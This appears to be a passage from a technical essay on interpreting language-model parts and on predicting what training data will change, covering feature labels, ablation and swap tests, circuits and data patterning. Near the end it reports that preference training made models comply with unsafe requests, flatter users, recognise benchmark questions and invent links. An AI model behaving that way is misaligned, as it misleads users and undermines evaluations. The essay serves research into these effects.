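Early methods wrote each label using only the examples that activated the feature most strongly. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* described giving GPT-4 five of a feature's 20 strongest snippets. Labels written this way tend to be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, because the labels described the strongest examples and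 missed weaker ones. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations avoids this, but Paulo and colleagues found that it can produce labels too broad to be useful.

Broad labels are common even when people write them. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 human-labeled features and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. Some of this overlap is harmless, since a model may well represent plural nouns in many layers. But a developer who learns that training will strengthen a "plural nouns" feature can't tell from the label how it differs from the other 100 features.

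Bushnaq and colleagues give several examples of VPD labels that are wrong or incomplete, or that would have to cover two roles:

- Two query subcomponents in layer 1 (numbers 149 and 497) tend to be active on the tokens just after the first token of a text, whatever those tokens are. Their labels missed this.
- An MLP subcomponent in layer 2 (773) is often needed when the model is about to write an object pronoun. Its label leaves this out.
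- An attention subcomponent in layer 3 (120) has a label about mathematics written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but it is sometimes slightly active on other text.
- An MLP subcomponent in layer 0 (3473) is active on female names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

The last of these matters for the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the subcomponent helps the model predict "her". A developer who suppressed the subcomponent to change how the model handles gender might also affect how it handles scientific text. The team noticed these problems while studying particular behaviours, so the problems don't show how often the 10,000 labels are wrong.

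Experts also make mistakes of this kind. An earlier paper described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this description on 150 texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### The random-network control

A label can be accurate without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, which made the models useless at predicting text. They then trained SAEs on these models' activations, labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing.

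For the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters), the scores were close to the trained networks' scores. The test can still detect bad features, because scores fell to about chance when the team replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random noise, so that the same word had a different embedding each time.

This is less strange than it sounds. A random network still passes along information about which tokens it received. The word "dog" has a similar effect on the activations each time, so an SAE can find a "dog" feature, and the label "the word dog" will be correct. The features from random networks were indeed mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, so training had clearly produced something more abstract. The average label score just didn't show it. (In the smallest models, the random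 networks did score noticeably lower.)

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. They fixed the directions that features read or write at random values, or let the write directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. A score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The result doesn't mean that random features are as good as learned ones, though, because the rest of each SAE still trained normally, and in the version where write directions could move, as much as 0.6 of a direction's length could come from training.

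A better measure for guiding training would be how much higher the labels score than labels for a random network. VPD's intruder comparison shows the 20% score expected from guessing but doesn't include a random network. Reporting separately on features that are active on a single word would also help. These features are easy to label but not very useful, because a developer can already find every example that contains "dog" with a text search.

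### Labels from agents that run experiments

A one-shot label depends on which examples the labelling model received. Newer systems use a language model as an agent that tests its own labels. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that writes new texts to test a proposed label, measures the feature's activations on them, and accepts, rejects or refines the label.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. One feature's original label was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the paper's agent found that the feature depended on informal French. Another feature had two unrelated labels that did about equally well, so the agent reported both.

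The overall results are less convincing than these cases. A refined label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the agent produced up to four refined labels for each original, and with four, a random ranking would put a refined label first 80% of the time. The agent also revised its labels in response to the same measures later used to rank them.

Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their agent, DAFI, writes texts that should activate a feature and near misses that should not, and the input score is high only if the label predicts both correctly. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. For output labels, which they scored by the words that a feature promotes or suppresses, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier one-shot method. DAFI could see its scores and revise its labels for up to ten rounds, so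 some of its lead probably comes from fitting the labels to the test. It also uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, so labelling 10,000 parts would take about 7.6 billion tokens.

Running experiments doesn't always lead to better explanations. Haklay and colleagues had an agent explain the roles of attention heads and MLP layers in six tasks that people had already analysed. It used about 14 tool calls per part and agreed with the published explanations about as often as a one-shot method did. This may be due to flaws in the test as much as to the agent, because some of the published explanations were doubtful and the language model, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of them. Newer models might make better use of the experiments, but they are also more likely to have been trained on the published explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review,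 notes that agents have not clearly benefited from current interpretability tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature's label. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature, and moderate if the label correctly predicts new examples, both active and inactive. Stronger evidence requires tests on near misses and counterexamples. By this standard, the evidence for VPD's labels is closest to weak, while the best agents' input labels meet much of the strongest standard. A developer could reasonably use one-shot labels for a first pass and pay for an agent only on the parts that a dataset seems likely to change.

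## Testing whether a part does what its label says

A label can predict when a part is active even if the network never uses that part, as with the sum of two residual-stream numbers in the small transformer. To find out what a part does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

The small transformer's one neuron can illustrate the main tests, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence. Its label is "mentions France, makes 'Paris' more likely". On "The capital of France is", the neuron has an activation of 2, which gives "Paris" and "London" a probability of 50% each.

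| Test | Result if the label is right | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check when the neuron is active | Its activation is 2 on texts about France and 0 on others | The network may not use the neuron |
| Remove the neuron | On the France text, "Paris" falls from 50% to 27% | The neuron may supply something that every answer needs |
| Swap its value between texts | On a text about Britain, copying in the value 2 raises "Paris" from 27% to 50% | The copied value may act through a route that the network never uses by itself |
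| Edit its weights | Doubling the vector it writes raises "Paris" to 73% on texts about France and changes nothing else | Side effects may appear on texts that nobody checked |

### Removing a part

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%.

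Yavuz ran similar experiments on other neurons in smaller models. In the first, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most and set them to zero. This cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect held for rephrased questions and new countries, so someone might have labelled the group "capital cities".

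But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size with a variation of about 0.12. The model needed this constant signal, but the signal apparently contained nothing about any particular capital. A developer who froze these neurons to protect the model's knowledge of capitals would probably be protecting something else.

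### Swaps and causal abstraction

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and copies the value of one part into a run on another input, the base. The base run then continues as usual. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers.

Suppose that someone labels one location in this network "the sum of the first two numbers". The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the label is right, the location holds 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, and copying that into the base run changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the location holds something else, the output will differ:

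| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| A copy of the first sum that the network never uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A probe could read the sum perfectly from the unused copy in the last row. This is why Geiger and colleagues argue that probes can't show which information a network uses.

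A single swap can be misleading. With (4, 2, 6) as the source, for example, the first two rows would both give 9, so the swap would not distinguish between them. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the share for which the network's output matches the prediction, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The predictions come from a simple algorithm, here "add the first two numbers, then add the third". Let C be the algorithm, S its intermediate sum, N the network and L the location that supposedly holds S. The test is whether

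$$C_{S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N_{L\leftarrow a'}(a)\quad\text{for all inputs }a\text{ and }a'$$

where the subscript means that S or L takes the value it has on input a′. If this holds for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy on the tested pairs doesn't establish an exact match.

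One strength of the test is that a model can fail it. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one based on BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. The other, which was right 46% of the time, showed no such structure. Partial matches seem common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examined them in GPT-2 small using the three-number task, comparing hypotheses about which numbers each layer had already added.

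Yavuz's second experiment used swaps on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the values of 12 chosen neurons into a run on the full question. Across three small models, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence than removal, because the output moved towards a particular answer. But copying values from an unrelated question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

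### The princess circuit

Several parts usually produce a behaviour together, so researchers often try to explain a whole circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their 67M-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They looked for a small set of VPD subcomponents that would still predict "her" with all the others switched off.

Six subcomponents in two pathways were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost". Four form the first pathway, which carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two form the second, which responds to the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model makes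 "his" the top prediction. These results make the circuit look like a good explanation.

The team then used an optimiser as an adversary, to choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on and by how much. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they instead searched for a circuit that could withstand such an adversary, they needed 150 subcomponents:

| What is switched on | Six-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
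|---|---|---|
| Only the circuit | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| The circuit and random amounts of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| The circuit and whatever the adversary chooses | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

A sufficient set of parts can leave out most of the explanation. Suppose part A adds 2 to the score for "her", part B adds 3 to the score for "his", and part C subtracts 1.5 from the score for "his" when the subject is female. The full model then scores "her" at 2 and "his" at 1.5, so "her" gets a probability of 62%. Part A by itself gives "her" 88%, which makes B and C look unnecessary. But if B stays on and C is off, "her" drops to 27%. C is needed to offset B, and testing A alone would not show this.

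Bushnaq and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation, that the six subcomponents make "her" more likely but don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. They also found a six-part circuit for "The prince lost his crown", which produces "his" when run on the princess prompt. This suggests that "his" may be the model's default, which something has to override to produce "her".

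The collapse of the six-part circuit may overstate the problem, since an adversary can align noise that would otherwise be harmless. The comparison also favoured the 150-part circuit, which the team had optimised to withstand an adversary. But the same problem appears in a second case that doesn't rely on an adversary. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. Removing one group of attention subcomponents from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the circuit, with everything outside the circuit switched off, leaves the probability near 1. A researcher who tested only the isolated circuit would conclude that the group was irrelevant.

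Even for the 150-part circuit, the team identified which parts matter but did not try to explain all of them. Incomplete explanations like this are fairly typical. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and usually explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A developer who watched only the six subcomponents could see no change in them while training switched the model from "her" to "his".

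### Editing an emoticon by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to change a behaviour by editing a labelled part. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, so that ":" would lead to ":o", without affecting colons in ordinary sentences. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere, and picked number 2359.

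They left its read direction unchanged and replaced its write direction with

$$U_{\text{new}}=-\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}$$

where u is the direction that raises the score for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because the subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. If the activation is −2 and α is 3, the subcomponent adds −2 × −3 = 6 units in the "o" direction.

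For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, which are small trained updates to a weight matrix, on 10 or 947 examples. Training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised them for changing other predictions. The team measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed, first on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon and then across the whole dataset:

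| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

The hand edit beat only the adapter trained on very little data, and on only one measure. The team calls the investigation very preliminary and says that "the example is cherry picked". They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to do nothing else, and flattery or dishonesty may not have such dedicated subcomponents. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and a write direction that disturbed the next layer less might do better.

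The team also weakened the experiment as a test of the label by using subcomponent 2359 itself to find the emoticons. They measured success only where it was active, so they would not have noticed emoticons it missed. The measure across the dataset skipped tokens where the subcomponent was important. If it was also important on some ordinary colons, the edit could have damaged those predictions without affecting that score. And since the team replaced the write direction, the result gives little evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote. A fairer test would use hand-labelled emoticons and ordinary colons.

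### Several accounts can pass the same test

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 smaller circuits inside it that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also used swaps to test two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly. Between them, the two algorithms could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

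The number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network but fell when a network had to learn several tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so the toy results may exaggerate the problem for them. But Yavuz's results on two-step questions suggest that the problem doesn't disappear. The 12 neurons changed which answer the model preferred in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data.

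*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers several replies, including that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. It also argues that choosing the simplest explanation won't always leave just one, since two explanations can be mirror images of each other and equally simple.

The pragmatic reply works better for a finished model than for one in training. For example, the XOR network could be described as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the same output for every input. But if training weakens the gate for "both", a developer can use the first description to predict that the network will start to accept two true inputs. The second description doesn't include that gate, so it can't be used to make that prediction. A developer therefore needs a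 description that stays accurate when the weights change a little, and can check this directly by changing them.

Swap tests have another weakness when a part is spread over many neurons. Researchers then need a map from the activations to the part, and they usually train that map to make the swaps work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. In their experiments, maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

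The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does. This restriction may exclude little of importance, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose that a model stores a subject's gender as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". It writes "are" if a second number is above zero and "is" otherwise. The second number is −0.5 for both words, so the model writes "is". Now someone proposes the sum of the two numbers as a part. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". To give the "man" sentence a sum of 0.5, the swap raises both numbers by 1, to 0 and 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". Gender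 now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

The team found a part like this in the language model Pythia-1B, and a more worrying one in Llama-3.1-8B. A benchmark had suggested that models might add two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one. The team found a two-dimensional part that seemed to hold this information. Swapping its value between sums often changed the answer as predicted. For example, giving 27 + 64 the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change 91 to 81. But removing the part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need it for addition. (Other parts may have compensated for the loss.)

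The carry part passed the swap test and failed the removal test, while Yavuz's capital-city neurons did the opposite, so a developer should run both tests. It also helps to check which side ordinary inputs fall on before any swap. In the gender example, "man" and "woman" both start on the "is" side, and only the swap moves one of them across. With a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, the team found that ordinary sentences were already on the side that matched their verbs.

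### Finding a part and choosing where to intervene

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where the model produces it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they corrupted the subject's name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Separately, they edited each fact at several layers.

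Knowing where a fact was located in the network was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. At the layer that the editing method normally used, the correlation between how strongly a fact was located there and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Of the several other kinds of edit tested, location helped to predict success for one, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by location.

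Later studies found similar results. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that researchers had linked to truthfulness, and found that optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well as edits to those heads. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled unlearning experiment in which researchers could accurately locate information they had inserted, but locating it did not predict which intervention would work better.

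The labels on the located parts may still be correct. But a correct label does not determine where to intervene, so a developer should compare several places. A successful edit is also weak evidence for a label unless the same edit fails elsewhere. The emoticon edit is fairly good evidence for its label because it relied on the subcomponent's read direction to single out emoticons, which would not have worked if the subcomponent responded equally to all colons.

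Training makes it harder to choose which parts to use, because the parts that matter may change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a location found before post-training. Its results suggest that gradient-based methods are better at finding the parts that will matter afterward.

### Networks that may not divide into meaningful parts

A split can also fail because the network has no meaningful parts of the kind sought. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal test for networks that sort inputs into classes. They divide the network into components that each score some of the classes, then combine the scores. The components must be smaller than the original network and must not overlap too much. Together, they must also give nearly the same answers as the original on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small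 change to the input would change the answer. Ordinary test accuracy can hide differences there, because two models might agree on 99% of test pictures but disagree on most of the pictures near a boundary.

Language transformers largely passed, while image models often failed. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may have intrinsic barriers to decomposition, though a failed search doesn't prove that no good split exists. Their components also correspond to output classes, not to concepts inside the network. Cammarata could name nearly every neuron in the last layer of a retrained image model, so a network might have parts that people can name even if it doesn't divide by class. The good results for language are also limited to classification and don't cover text generation.

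A developer doesn't have to know in advance whether a behaviour has a separable part. If it has none, removing any candidate part should either have little effect on the behaviour or damage other behaviours too.

### What to ask for before using a label in training

The evidence needed depends on what the developer will do with the label. If it only flags training examples for a person to read, a mistake may waste time or miss some examples, and a good score on new text is probably enough. If the developer plans to strengthen or block the part during training, the minimum should be higher:

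- The label predicts when the part is active on new text, including near misses and samples from the training data in question.
- Removing the part changes the behaviour more than removing random parts with similar activations.
- Copying in the part's value from a similar input that differs in the labelled concept moves the output as the label predicts. Copying it from an input with the same concept changes little.
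- These results still hold when other, supposedly irrelevant parts are partly switched off.
- A small trial edit has the predicted effect, and the same edit to other parts does not. Side effects stay small on text that someone chose without using the part.

Running all these tests on every part of a large model would take a lot of computation, but developers only need to test the few parts that training will act on. When several parts will change together, developers should test them as a group. In Yavuz's two-step questions, swapping several neurons at once had only about 80% of the effect expected from their separate effects.

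## Predicting which named parts a dataset will change

Tests like these describe the model as it is now. To guide training, a developer also needs to know which labelled parts a piece of data would change, preferably before training on it. Goodfire gives the example of a maths solution written in pirate-speak. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time.

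### Scoring the features in one text

Goodfire uses an SAE on the residual stream to split this lesson into features. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the residual stream at token t. A feature's score is its activation f times the inner product of its direction d with the gradient, averaged over the T tokens:

$$s_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Suppose the text has two tokens, and the SAE has one feature for maths and one for pirate speech:

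| Feature | First token | Second token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 | 0 × −0.1 = 0 | −0.3 |
| Pirate speech | 1 × −0.1 = −0.1 | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 | −0.65 |

A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on this text should strengthen both the pirate feature and the maths feature. Making the pirate feature 10% stronger would lower the loss about twice as much as doing the same to the maths feature, so the text should teach the model more about pirate speech than about maths.

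In Goodfire's example, the text also strengthened features for "encouraging and positive language" and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". Someone reading the text for possible side effects would probably not have predicted either.

These scores are only a local estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. In the small transformer from the first section, the gradient on the third number of the residual stream was −0.5 and the loss was 0.69. Raising that number by 4 lowers the loss only to about 0.02, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. If the gradient stayed the same, the loss would fall by 2, to below zero, which is impossible. Similarly, strengthening the pirate feature might soon stop lowering the loss, and later steps would mostly strengthen something else.

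The formula also gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive throughout a text, even if training would activate it. At the second token, for example, the gradient along the maths direction is −0.1, so slightly more activation in that direction would help, but the product is 0 because the activation is 0. A feature that helps at one token and hurts at another can average out to zero too. Finally, training changes weights that the model uses for every other text, so the score for this text doesn't show whether the model will talk like a pirate only in maths problems or everywhere.

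Goodfire presents the scores as an illustration and doesn't test how well they predict what a trained model does. Two other papers suggest that a single gradient can still be informative. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to forecast which passages a model will learn to repeat word for word, based on the model's loss on each passage before fine-tuning and how quickly one gradient step reduces it. The classifier needs examples from one earlier fine-tuning run, but also works on other subjects, model families and model sizes. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to improve on the local estimate by extrapolating from the first gradient direction over many tiny steps to estimate which parts of the model will matter after fine-tuning.

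### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data allows forecasts without gradients, because the features that differ between preferred and rejected answers are good candidates for what DPO will teach the model. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire based their forecasts on this idea and tested them on Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with about 260,000 pairs of answers.

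They first trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through SFT but not DPO. (The paper gives the SAE's layer as 24 in one place and 20 in another.) To limit the effects of feature splitting, they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts, which left 814 clusters.

The first kind of forecast starts from the responses. For each pair of answers, the method checks whether each feature in a cluster R is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer (c) and in the rejected one (r). The cluster's score for the pair is

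$$u=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}\big(\mathbf{1}\{c_j>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_j>0.01\}\big)$$

where each **1** equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. Suppose a cluster has four features related to refusing requests. If the rejected answer activates three of them and the preferred answer activates one, the score is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. If −0.5 is also the average for all pairs about weapons, and the average for the rest of the dataset is +0.1, the difference is −0.6. The forecast is then that DPO will make refusals rarer when the conversation is about weapons.

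Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset matters because preferred answers may be longer, which gives every feature more chances to appear. Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. If they had grouped pairs by the difference between the answers, the groups would have shown strong differences just because of how they were formed.

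The 814 clusters and 512 groups form over 400,000 combinations, and some will appear to have large effects by chance. The method keeps only those whose effect has the same sign in two halves of the data. Pure noise would pass this check half the time, but the method ranks combinations by the smaller of the two effects, so most of the noise should rank low.

The second kind of forecast selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of features, then compares how the preferred and rejected answers differ on those pairs with how they differ on the others. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests, which is usually desirable, from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. The two can look the same in an overall count of refusals.

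### What the forecasts found in Dolci

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared the features in its answers to prompts from the dataset before and after training. The forecasts that started from responses accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9), while those that started from prompts accounted for about 58% (R² = 0.58). Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to how rare many of the prompt clusters are. A typical one covers about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

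An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because DPO is designed to move a model towards the preferred answers, and the test prompts came from the training data. The same SAE produced the forecasts and the measurements, so any concept it missed was absent from both. It explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci. The figures would mean more alongside a simple baseline, such as counting which words are more common in preferred answers.

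The specific findings are more useful because other tests could confirm them. The response-based forecasts showed that many pairs in Dolci reward complying with unsafe requests. On standard safety benchmarks, the model refused harmful requests less often after DPO. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but afterward it largely complied, with added disclaimers. Three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although the largest had trained on a different preference dataset. DPO also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, so some of the change was probably welcome.

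The prompt-based forecasts led to four narrower problems, all of which became more common after DPO:

- Flattering users who propose speculative physics theories.
- Writing fan fiction on taboo subjects.
- Recognising which benchmark a question comes from, which makes test scores less trustworthy.
- Adding links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented.

Bhalla and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show what share of the forecasts is right. The fan fiction case also shows that one dataset may not explain a behaviour by itself. A version of the method for unpaired data found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data that the model had trained on earlier. DPO on other kinds of fan fiction might therefore have been enough to strengthen the habit. (Whether a developer can prevent these changes is a matter for the next section.)

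### Susceptibilities

The inverse problem is to choose data that will produce a particular structure inside the model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) presents a solution of the same name. Wang and Murfet work at Timaeus, and Goodfire's essay lists patterning among its inspirations.

Their method begins by making many copies of a trained model, each with small random changes to the weights of one part, such as an attention head. All other weights stay fixed, and the sampling favours copies with a low loss. The average rise in loss across the copies, μ, measures how much the model's performance depends on the exact weights in that part.

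A susceptibility measures how μ would change if one token, in its context, counted for slightly more in the training data. It comes from a covariance across the altered copies:

$$\chi=-\text{Cov}\big(\phi,\;\ell-L\big)$$

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. Suppose φ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three copies, and ℓ − L is 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance of φ and ℓ − L is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Giving the token more weight would make the third copy less likely, because that copy predicts it worst. The third copy also has the largest φ, so μ would fall.

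Susceptibilities also seem to pick out patterns that people can recognise. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed them for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The tokens formed hundreds of clusters, including ones for the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code. According to Wang and Murfet, half of these clusters matched SAE features from a slightly larger model.

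If χ is a table with a row for each part and a column for each token, a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the parts by

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

Patterning turns this around. Given a desired change in the parts, it solves for the change in the data:

$$dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The symbol χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. Suppose head A has a susceptibility of 2 to repeated names and 1 to code, while head B has 0 and 1. A developer who wants to raise μ by 0.1 for head B alone adds 0.1 units of code. That would also raise μ by 0.1 for head A, so the developer removes 0.05 units of repeated names to cancel that increase.

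Some targets cannot be reached because no reweighting of the available data affects them. Others have such small susceptibilities that reaching them requires a large change in the data, and the equation may no longer hold because it assumes small changes.

### Two patterning experiments

The first experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs. Models like this develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. One head attends to the previous token, and a later head uses that information to find the earlier "the" and copy what followed it.

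Wang and Murfet found a pattern in the table of susceptibilities that linked this circuit to repeated text. They used it to identify the tokens most involved in induction, then multiplied the training loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With 2 and 4, it formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained with the normal weighting of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weighting of 4 often had three.

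The changes went in the predicted direction, but researchers already knew that repeated text drives this circuit. A simple search for repeated phrases might have found most of the same tokens. As a side effect, a weight of 0 somewhat changed the model's responses to numbers and word endings. The models trained with normal weighting also had the lowest loss on ordinary text.

In the second experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Wang and Murfet used the excluded sequences to find out which rule a model had learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them all, for an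 accuracy of 1, while a model that counts brackets accepts them all, for an accuracy of 0.

The theory behind susceptibilities predicts that when two solutions fit the data equally well, training will favour the one that requires less precise weights. The local learning coefficient measures how precise the weights must be. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 existing models and looked for training examples that would raise the coefficient for one rule more than for the other. The two types that stood out were "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and "almost equal" sequences, which have two more brackets of one kind than of the other.

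They then added many examples of one type to the 200,000 training sequences, removed other incorrectly nested ones and trained 100 new models on each version:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

When the training data included more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. Both rules give the same answer for every added example, so a developer who looked only for examples that reward the wrong rule would have found none. This shows that data can change how a model generalises without containing examples of the resulting behaviour.

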